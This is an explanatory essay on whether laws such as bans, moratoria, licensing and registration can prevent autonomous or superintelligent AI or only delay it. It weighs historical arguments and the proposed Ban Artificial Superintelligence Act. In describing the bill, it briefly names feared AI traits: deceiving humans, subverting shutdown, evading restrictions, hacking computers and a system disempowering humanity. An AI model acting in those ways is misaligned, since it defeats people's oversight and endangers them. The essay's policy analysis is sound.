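# Whether Law Can Prevent the Development of Autonomous AI or Only Delay It

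## Autonomous AI and the kinds of law that could forbid it

Autonomous AI is artificial intelligence that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Most such systems today are agents, which combine a large language model (a neural network trained on huge quantities of text) with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. An agent can take a general instruction, draw up a plan and act on it. Companies sell agents that write software, deal with customers and do research. Some scientists and politicians want the law to forbid the most autonomous or most capable AI. A common reply is that somebody would build the forbidden systems anyway, so the law would at best delay them. The strength of that reply depends a good deal on which systems the law covers and at what stage it intervenes.

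### Degrees of autonomy

No sharp line separates an autonomous system from a tool. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five levels, based on how much the model decides and how much people decide beforehand. The table illustrates each level with an invented example, a system that buys supplies for a hospital.

| Level | What the model decides | The hospital example |
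|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Answers a clerk's question about which gloves are cheapest |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sends urgent requests to one queue and routine ones to another |
| Tool call | How to run a function that people have chosen | Searches a supplier's price list for the right item |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Compares suppliers, places orders and chases late deliveries until the shelves are full |
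| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, and what new code to write and run | Writes its own software for bargaining with suppliers, and runs it |

From the fourth level up, the system breaks a goal into subgoals by itself and may work for hours or days before anyone looks at what it has done.

Mitchell and colleagues reserve their top level, "fully autonomous", for systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. Coding agents in 2026 routinely write and run code, but mostly within limits that somebody has set, such as an isolated computer or a requirement to ask permission before doing anything irreversible. Removing those limits moves the same model up a level. Autonomy in this sense depends more on the whole product than on the model inside it, which is a problem for any law that tries to forbid it during training.

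In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes autonomy, meaning independence of action, from two properties often confused with it: generality, the range of tasks a system can do, and intelligence, how well it does them. A chess program plays better than any person but can do nothing else. A driverless taxi acts independently, but only to drive. The chatbots of 2023 could discuss almost anything but mostly acted only when prompted. Aguirre worries about systems that are high in all three properties, a combination that only humans had in early 2025.

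Whether a system is autonomous is a separate question from whose goals it serves. Aguirre calls a system obedient if it is loyal to its user and sovereign if it acts mainly on goals of its own, and he sees some tension in an agent being both autonomous and obedient. Yet companies are trying to sell agents of this kind, which carry out a task the customer chose without anyone approving their steps.

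### Superintelligence and self-improvement

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Aguirre defines it more strictly, as AI that outperforms the combined expertise of humanity. Neither definition requires autonomy. A superintelligence could, in principle, do nothing but answer questions, although Aguirre expects the kind companies are pursuing to have goals and agency.

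In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Aguirre treats it as the last in a series of feedback loops that mostly get faster. Commercial success pays for better hardware over several years. People with AI assistance develop new models in a year or two, while AI systems generate training data within months and write some of their own tools in days or weeks. In March 2025, Aguirre classed the last loop, in which AI systems improve themselves without people, as not yet possible.

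The loops that still involve people have since sped up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the current speed-up. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate also describes people working faster with AI's help, which is some way short of AI working without them. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely, with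 some uncertainty, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

### What agents can do now

The usual measure for agents is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which an agent has a 50% success rate. To calculate it, METR gives the agent more than a hundred software tasks, estimates how long a skilled person needs for each, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the figure measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish several times faster than people do.

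*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, and most legislatures need more than a year to pass a major statute.

AI models do less well at work that calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff had models design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, though the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above it" within a year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on the group's own tasks, and none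 met Epoch's standard for employees.

### What a law can forbid, and when

A law can apply to an AI system at five stages: research into the methods, training, possession, deployment and use. Training the most capable models takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, known as the training compute. It produces a file of parameters, which anyone who possesses it can copy. A company deploys the system by offering it to customers, who then use it. If the developer publishes the parameters, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can copy the file and run it.

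| Instrument | What it does | Where it can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids an activity with no set end date | Any stage |
| Moratorium | Forbids it until a date, or until a stated condition holds | Any stage |
| Licensing | Forbids it without permission, which depends on meeting a standard | Any stage, most naturally training and deployment |
| Registration | Obliges the developer to tell a public body what it has built | Training, deployment, use |
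| Liability | Makes somebody pay for harm after it happens | Mainly deployment and use |
| Pacing | Slows frontier development without stopping it | Mainly training |

Suppose a company called Harrow trains its own large model and uses it to build a fully autonomous agent that does a hospital's purchasing for ten days at a stretch. A ban on training with more than a set amount of compute (a compute threshold) stops Harrow before it has a model, provided Harrow obeys or the authorities catch it. If the ban covers only deployment, Harrow may still train the model, keep it and let it run the company's own purchasing. A ban on use applies to the hospital. The law has to forbid possession if it is to cover someone who has downloaded another developer's open-weight model and is keeping it for later. A moratorium imposes the same prohibitions temporarily, so Harrow has reason to keep its engineers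 and buy chips to use when the prohibitions end.

Under licensing, Harrow has to persuade a regulator beforehand, perhaps by showing that a hospital manager can halt the agent at any moment. A regulator can turn licensing into a ban by setting a standard that nobody can meet, and with AI this could happen by accident. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that drug companies have an established science of which risks to test for and how, whereas AI companies do not. Hadfield proposes that governments set the outcome they want, for example that a model should not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon. Governments would then license private firms to turn this outcome into technical requirements, and these firms would compete for the AI companies' business.

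Registration would require less of Harrow. Under the scheme that Hadfield and two co-authors proposed in 2023, the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time) tells the government in confidence how much compute and what data went into the model, which tests the developer has run and what risks it knows of. The model does not have to pass any test. But commercial buyers such as the hospital would face penalties for failing to check the registration, so an official could quickly stop sales by suspending it. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch" and would extend it to individual agents. Suspension would stop sales of the system but leave the trained model on Harrow's servers, and Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use would have to check for registration.

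Liability lets Harrow go ahead but makes it pay if, for example, the agent buys the wrong drug and a patient falls ill. Aguirre wants developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence to face strict liability, under which the injured person need not prove carelessness. Liability deters less once the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay, and the harms that worry Aguirre most are that large. Pacing, the subject of several public calls in 2026, would let Harrow keep training new models, but more slowly, for instance under a yearly limit on the growth of its training compute.

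So only a ban, a moratorium or a refused licence can keep a system from existing, and only if it takes effect before deployment. The claim that law merely delays AI is an objection to these measures.

### The law as it stands

No major jurisdiction is known to forbid autonomous AI as such. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits particular practices, including using AI to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm, to exploit vulnerabilities of age or disability, to score people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment, or to build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images. The Act's definition of an AI system includes the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", but the Act does not prohibit any level. For uses it classes as high-risk, it requires a design that lets people oversee the system.

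An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, arguably comes closer to restricting autonomy. It took effect in 2018, and Hadfield considers it perhaps the first regulation of AI. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made by a machine alone. This right restricts the use of autonomous systems but not their development.

Other jurisdictions have less law of this kind. When Hadfield wrote, the United States did not register AI models, while China registered algorithms and chatbots. President Biden's 2023 executive order did little more than require developers to tell the government when they trained a model above a compute threshold and to share certain test results. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Two members of Congress introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become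 law.

### Who wants a prohibition, and of what

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They reviewed products, industry surveys and research to assess how the benefits and risks for fourteen values, including privacy and accuracy, change at higher levels of autonomy. Their clearest argument concerns security. At the first four levels, developers control the code that an agent can reach and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can create security breaches that no developer foresaw. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking one warning system against another.

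Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit. This is hard to reconcile with their own survey, in which the help an agent can give, and to some extent the time it can save, increase with autonomy. The missile story supports keeping a person in charge of grave decisions, but it gives little guidance on where to draw the line among the five levels. They also consider an objection from some writers that artificial general intelligence, which several companies are trying to build, would be fully autonomous by nature. Forbidding full autonomy would then mean giving up artificial general intelligence and the economic and scientific gains its advocates expect. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system if anyone builds it. They ask developers to adopt the levels, and they call for reliable means of human override and methods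 of verifying that an agent stays within its limits, but they do not draft a statute.

The better-known demand targets superintelligence instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The statement cites risks ranging from the loss of jobs and civil liberties to human extinction. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute has since counted more than 70,000 signatures.

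Supporters disagree about what to call the proposed prohibition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and presented it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The AI Safety Newsletter described the signatories as a coalition for a moratorium. "Moratorium" seems the better word, since the prohibition would end once its conditions were met. But the statement names no authority that could declare that scientists had reached a consensus, and without such an authority the moratorium would in practice be a ban.

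Mitchell and colleagues would forbid Harrow's agent if it wrote and ran code without preset limits, however mediocre it was at everything except purchasing, but the October statement would not cover it. The October statement would forbid a superintelligence that only answered questions, while Mitchell and colleagues would not. Aguirre, co-founder and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, would forbid systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, and would enforce this mainly with hard caps on the computation that developers may use to train and run AI. Other researchers have drafted an international agreement to put the October statement into practice, and they expect it to delay superintelligence, potentially for decades.

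## The argument that a ban can only delay

Critics of a ban hold that delay is the most any law could achieve, and they often imply that it would be short. Spelled out, the delay argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Autonomous AI gives a large economic or military advantage to whoever has it.
2. Because of this advantage, someone will always want to build it.
3. No law can detect and stop every builder.
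4. Therefore someone will build it, whatever the law says.
5. Therefore a ban changes only the date and the builder.

The argument that someone will build autonomous AI works only if at least one builder whom the law misses has the money, equipment and skill to do it. The premises do not guarantee this, because they would still be true if the law stopped every well-funded laboratory and missed only hobbyists who could never have succeeded.

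A ban on autonomous AI would leave other AI legal, so the advantage of breaking the ban depends on how much better an autonomous system is than one whose steps a person approves. Harrow, the invented company whose agent buys a hospital's supplies, would have little reason to risk prosecution if a clerk with a good chatbot could get nearly the same prices, but a very good reason if the agent could replace the purchasing departments of four hundred hospitals.

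### From Vinge to McGinnis

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted machines of greater than human intelligence within thirty years, and thought that governments could not prevent them even if every government feared them. He wrote that every advance in automation brings so great a competitive advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

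Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace such claims from Vinge through the inventor Ray Kurzweil to the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman. They note that Vinge added the appeal to competition in 1993, having asserted the same outcome without it ten years earlier. In their view, these predictions rest more on beliefs about how history works than on technical facts, and the beliefs create pressure to build autonomous AI first. If so, the premise that someone will always want to build it is partly self-fulfilling. A government that feels sure its rival will build it has a reason to start, and once it starts, the rival has the same reason.

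Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in an essay for Wired (2000) for what he called relinquishment. He wanted people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies and, if necessary, stop pursuing the knowledge behind them. He had in mind genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms) and robotics, including intelligent robots, which he thought possible by 2030. Joy conceded that ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely, and that companies were developing these technologies for profit. Verification, or checking that they had stopped, would require inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale and with some loss of privacy. He still thought verification a difficult problem "but not an unsolvable one", and expected it to be hardest where forbidden work looks most like legitimate work. He also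 wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The United States had concluded that such weapons were hard to create but easy to copy, so developing them would arm terrorists and hostile states and leave Americans less safe. The same reasoning would apply to superintelligence if governments became convinced that nobody could control it, because it would also harm the country that built it. The premise that autonomous AI gives its builder an advantage therefore assumes that the builder stays in control of it, which many supporters of a ban deny.

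Within months, Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy in *Promise + Peril*, calling it "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations to give up technological advance. He saw nanotechnology as the product of a general trend towards smaller devices, with many separate projects and no centre that anyone could shut down. He argued that abandoning a broad field would drive the work underground and leave dangerous expertise to the least responsible people, such as terrorists. But he accepted narrow prohibitions, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could copy itself in the natural environment. By his own account, he and Joy both wanted some prohibition but disagreed about how broad it should be.

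Kurzweil expected underground work to continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", but it would probably face other impediments. If, as Joy observed, companies develop these technologies for profit, a law that closes the market removes much of the money. An underground laboratory cannot raise billions from investors, advertise for engineers or sell subscriptions to hospitals. A ban therefore weakens the commercial motive, which proponents of the delay argument treat as fixed. It weakens the military motive much less, since an army does not need a market.

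In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, Max More asked how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group when nuclear weapons had spread despite being relatively easy to detect. He added that coercive enforcement would turn Joy's utopia into a "frightening dystopia". People still make this objection. According to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026), after Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training, the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

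Hodak objects to the surveillance that enforcement would require, but this does not show that enforcement is impossible. A state that watched every computer could presumably enforce the ban. The premise about detection is easier to defend, though weaker, if it reads "no law that a free society would accept can detect and stop every builder". How much surveillance a ban would take then depends on what a builder needs. Watching a few hundred large data centres would take far less than watching every home computer.

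The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general claim in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His Technological Completion Conjecture is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease". Funding and policy can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but a neglected capability still arrives eventually, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made it so easy that it takes very little effort. If a law forbade large training runs for sixty years while chips and mathematics kept improving for other purposes, a small laboratory might by then be able to do in a week what once took a giant data centre.

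Bostrom offered this as a conjecture and described two ways it could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though science in general continued. A lasting ban would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that a ban cannot last is assuming the point in dispute. The conjecture also sets no date for development. Bostrom adds that having a capability does not mean using it, so the conjecture gives no reason to expect a ban on deployment to fail.

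In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, applied the argument to legislation. He pointed out that relinquishing AI would require specific legal prohibitions, and judged these "certain to be ineffective", at least under the technology and geopolitics of the time. He argued that if the United States stopped alone, hostile states would have more reason to continue. A global agreement would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and worse ones, because a bomb involves relatively few technologies and a great deal of infrastructure, whereas there are many routes to advanced AI and research on it "can be done in a garage".

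McGinnis also objected to Joy's idea of an oath. He argued that many scientists would refuse to swear it because they do not share Joy's fears. Governments would not let their scientists keep it, companies would pay them to break it, and even a scientist who meant to keep it could not predict which discoveries would advance AI. For similar reasons, he doubted that a country could enforce a ban on its own residents. He proposed that the United States fund research into AI that would not harm people and have panels of scientists choose the projects.

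McGinnis's point about garages is weaker now, at least for the most capable models, because training one in 2026 takes a huge data centre full of specialised chips. He had limited his claim to the technology of the time, and changes since then have made a ban easier to enforce, though that could reverse if training becomes cheap. His point about rival states holds up better because it does not depend on how large a laboratory has to be.

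### The case from the history of invention

The fullest recent version of the argument is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley and argue that bans and other barriers "only delay the inevitable". In their account, each technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. Inventors discover rather than design this "tech tree", so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses.

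Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous invention as part of their evidence. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method of extracting aluminium that the industry still uses. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office on the same day in 1876 with filings for nearly identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought that discoveries were normally made by several people independently and that those made only once needed special explanation.

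These cases are good evidence that stopping one inventor changes little. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. By the same reasoning, if one company gave up autonomous AI, another would soon take its place. But nobody had forbidden Hall, Héroult, Whittle or von Ohain to do their work, so their success is weak evidence about what a law binding all of them at once would do. It is stronger evidence against a ban in only one country, since the inventors in two of these pairs lived in different countries.

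Barnett and colleagues also use an example from AI to show how quickly an invention follows once its prerequisites exist. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The example also shows that one of the prerequisites was a very large quantity of manufactured and sold hardware, which a government can restrict more easily than an idea.

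Barnett and colleagues take the rest of their historical evidence from civilisations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than ten thousand years. Yet both had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, currency, a concept of zero, tax officials, hereditary nobles and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which every society eventually finds.

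Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, points out in his reply, *Technocalvinism*, that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never built a cart. He thinks the lack of horses and oxen does not fully explain this, because people can push a wheelbarrow and the Incas had llamas. He adds that the ancient Greeks built a geared astronomical computer that nobody matched until the fourteenth century at the earliest, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

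Drago's examples weaken the claim that societies develop the same things in the same order. They weaken the delay argument less, because no law kept the Aztecs from building carts, and modern societies are not isolated on separate continents. The main problem with comparing civilisations is that the comparison doesn't specify how long convergence can take. Carts had existed in Eurasia for about five thousand years when Cortés landed. If two societies can differ by that much and still count as converging, then a ban could delay autonomous AI for thousands of years without contradicting the claim that societies converge.

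### Which technologies the claim covers

Barnett and colleagues admit that people have restricted some technologies. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and dams do the same job for nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Human cloning looks like "a genuine counterexample", but it would take many decades to give a country any competitive benefit, and people have been able to attempt it for only about one generation. They therefore limit their claim to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They argue that attempts to prevent these will fail, and cite the failure of laws against printing, machinery exports and strong encryption.

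They place AI in this group because a machine could in principle do any task, so a country that refused it would soon fall far behind. They also argue that autonomous systems will beat AI that assists people, using cleaning as an example. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

The example is persuasive for cleaning, but less so for work that a person can improve by checking it. Under the essay's own rule, a technology is easy to restrain when it has a good substitute. If supervised AI delivers most of the benefit, it is a substitute for autonomous AI roughly as coal was for nuclear power. Drago makes a version of this case, arguing that tools which assist people will improve faster because they have more customers. He cites solar power, which governments subsidised until it could compete with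 fossil fuels. But he relied partly on the poor performance of agents in 2025, and the best agents can now handle the week-long tasks that Faisal reported. As systems become able to complete more steps correctly, having a person approve each step costs more, and the gap between autonomous AI and its legal substitute widens.

Both sides have a commercial interest in their argument. Mechanize profits if engineers and investors expect full automation, and its essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago considers recruitment the purpose of the argument. He says that AI companies depend on a small number of talented people, and that Mechanize recruits them more easily if they believe that refusing would change nothing. Workshop Labs is developing personal AI models of the kind that Drago recommends. These interests don't show that either argument is wrong, but they are reasons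 to check the examples.

Drago also argues that people who really thought an outcome was inevitable would not bother to work for it. This argument is weaker, because someone can believe that a thing will happen and want it sooner. Barnett and colleagues take this position, saying that the real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. But if a company's efforts can hasten automation, a law that stops those efforts can postpone it. They object that postponement would withhold medical cures and great wealth, but this is a claim about the value of delay, and it would matter just as much if automation were not inevitable.

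### What would refute it

Drago twice calls the essay's thesis unfalsifiable, meaning that no evidence could count against it. He first objects that if a society fails to invent something, a defender can always say that it would have done so eventually. He also objects that if people give up a technology, a defender can take that as proof that its advantage was not overwhelming.

No observation could disprove the claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies whatever it chooses. If a critic found a useful technology that nobody had built in five hundred years, a defender could reply that five hundred years was not long enough.

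The claim about quick, overwhelming advantages is easier to test. If several states knew how to build something, judged beforehand that it would give them a decisive advantage, and all left it unbuilt for thirty years, that would refute the claim, or at least a version of it with a thirty-year limit. The judgement has to come beforehand so that nobody can infer the size of the advantage from the outcome. Barnett and colleagues partly follow this rule, since anyone could have established the price of coal and the slow benefits of cloning before any government passed a law. But they never say how quick or how overwhelming an advantage must be, or how long a prohibition must last to count as a success. Drago is therefore right about the broad thesis, but about the narrow one only until somebody supplies those numbers.

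He also objects that the essay narrows its claim halfway through. Narrowing a claim to fit the evidence is normally a virtue, but the essay's opening statement, that the future course of civilisation is already fixed, does not follow from the narrower claim. That claim supports only a prediction about a small class of technologies, and whether autonomous AI belongs to that class depends on how it compares with supervised AI.

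### What "unenforceable" can mean

People who call a ban unenforceable may mean that the authorities could not catch any violations, that they would miss some, or that one missed violation would defeat the law. These claims differ greatly in strength, and the delay argument is often persuasive because it shifts from one to another.

If the authorities could catch nobody, a ban would restrain only people who chose to obey it, and it would follow almost immediately that a ban can only delay autonomous AI. McGinnis came close to saying that nobody could be caught when he described AI research as happening in garages. That is hard to believe of frontier training in 2026, given the size of the data centres.

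The authorities would almost certainly miss some violations, but that is true of every law. Police fail to solve many murders, and nobody concludes that the law against murder only delays them. A law that fails to stop some violations still prevents others. If a ban on fully autonomous purchasing agents kept nineteen out of twenty hospitals from using one, most people would call it a success despite the one violation.

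Whether one missed violation is enough to defeat a ban depends on the harm the law is meant to prevent. It clearly is not enough in the case of Harrow's agent, but it may well be for a superintelligence nobody could control, since a single such system could do the damage the ban exists to prevent. A model whose parameters leak falls in between, because one violation can become thousands of copies, but the authorities might still limit the harm if running each copy took equipment they could trace.

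The conclusion that someone will build autonomous AI requires only that the authorities miss at least one builder capable of finishing, so it can hold even if violations are detectable. To conclude that the ban has failed, a critic must also show that one success is enough. This step is strongest for superintelligence and weakest for the ordinary agents that companies sell now. But a critic who makes it has to accept that if a single violation could be catastrophic, there is more reason to enforce the ban strictly, and a society might reasonably tolerate more inspection than it would for purchasing software.

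### Years or generations

"It only delays" can mean that a ban postpones autonomous AI by a few years or by generations. In The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*, the blogger Kevin Kelly surveyed a thousand years of bans and wrote that "prohibitions are in effect postponements". This is true whether a law lasts six months or three centuries.

Suppose that each year a ban has the same chance, *p*, of failing, meaning that a capable builder develops autonomous AI despite the law. The chance that the ban still holds after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average wait until it fails is 1/*p* years.

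| Chance of failure each year | Average wait | Chance of holding 10 years | Chance of holding 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 11% | Almost nil |
| 5% | 20 years | 60% | 8% |
| 1% | 100 years | 90% | 61% |

In every row, the probability that the ban has failed approaches certainty as time passes. The claim that autonomous AI is inevitable is correct to that extent, but the average wait could be five years or a century.

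The yearly chance of failure doesn't have to stay constant either. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that it would rise, since general progress makes any neglected technology easier to build, and a ban on training that left chips free to improve would become harder to enforce each year. The chance would fall if governments improved enforcement faster than building became easier. Failure is certain only if the sum of the yearly chances over all future years is infinite. If the chance began at 2% a year and fell gradually, halving every decade, the ban would have about a 74% chance of never failing. Nobody knows the true figures, but anyone who argues that a ban must fail needs some reason to think that the yearly chance will not keep shrinking.

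The evidence for inevitability mostly concerns the long run. Bostrom's conjecture has no date, separate civilisations arrived at the same inventions thousands of years apart, and Barnett and colleagues allow that people have refrained from cloning humans for a generation. Simultaneous inventions came within months of each other, but no ban stood in their way. The support for a delay of only a few years comes from the argument that a rival company or state would carry on at nearly full speed. If rivals stopped as well, little in the history of invention would suggest that the delay had to be short.

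The length of a delay also depends on when autonomous AI would have arrived without the law, and forecasts of this vary widely. In a debate summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation and put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20%. His opponent, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put that chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. A ban that left most research legal and lapsed in 2035 might have delayed the technology by eight years if Kokotajlo was right, or not at all if it would not have been ready until 2040 anyway.

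Some people who want AI development to stop accept that it would start again. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), the researcher Katja Grace argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding excessive regulation. She thinks a stop is unlikely to last extremely long, because people will not forget about the technology if it is as good as its advocates think, and she sees this as a reason to worry less about stopping.

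The historian Michael Bess is more pessimistic about how long people could keep postponing such machines. In *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020), he would welcome postponing them indefinitely, until somebody could guarantee their safety, but he thinks the historical record gives little reason to expect this. He also doubts that anyone will ever be able to give that guarantee. If nobody can, the postponement would have no natural end, and each generation would have to decide again whether to continue it.

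## Whether a law can define what it forbids

Anyone who argues that no law can detect and stop every builder assumes that people can tell a forbidden system from a permitted one. An engineer has to know before starting a training run whether the result will be legal. An inspector has to know what to look for, and a jury has to decide whether the prosecutor has shown that the system is forbidden. If these people interpret the law's wording differently, a ban can fail even when nobody hides anything.

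A legislature can define forbidden AI by the outcome it might cause, its capabilities, its precursor traits (abilities that tend to appear before the feared capability) or the inputs used to make it. These definitions differ greatly in how early anyone can apply them.

| Definition by | Example | When anyone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI that could destroy humanity | Perhaps only afterwards |
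| Capability | AI that exceeds people at most cognitive tasks | After training, by testing |
| Precursor trait | AI that can hack into computers | After training, but on weaker models |
| Input | AI whose training took 10²⁵ operations or more | Before training starts |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most ambitious American attempt, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), uses all four. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

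The bill would permanently ban any system that meets either of its two definitions of artificial superintelligence. The first, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, covers any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. The second covers any system that could devise and carry out a plan to wipe out humanity or take away its power.

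The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Del Schlangen, in Reason (November 2026), quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and mentions another, the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, since Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes Sanders's office listing it among the abilities the bill would outlaw.

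The law would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits. Use inside the company that built it would count as deployment. Harrow, the hypothetical company with the hospital purchasing agent, could not keep a forbidden agent for its own purchasing. If it did, its investors would be breaking the law too.

The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people are generally reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An engineer who kept working on a model after seeing test results that suggested it could hack into computers would probably be reckless. An engineer who never ran the test would know less about the risk, so companies have a reason not to test unless another rule requires it.

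Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets the maximum sentence at 20 years in prison and compares it to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, explains as dissolution by a court. Ganglani contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose largest fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. Whether these penalties would deter people is a separate question from whether people can tell what the law forbids.

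The bill also includes, alongside its permanent ban, a temporary pause on advanced AI, which covers systems whose training took 10²⁵ or more operations. As Stan describes it, the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The pause has no fixed end date, so Congress would prolong it if it were slow to fund the department.

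The bill has not become law. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, could accept a pause of several years and wants an AI agency, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes the permanent ban as going too far. Britain has its own proposal, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

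### Defining by outcome

A ban on any AI that could wipe out humanity forbids exactly what its supporters fear. It covers every such system, including any built by methods not yet invented.

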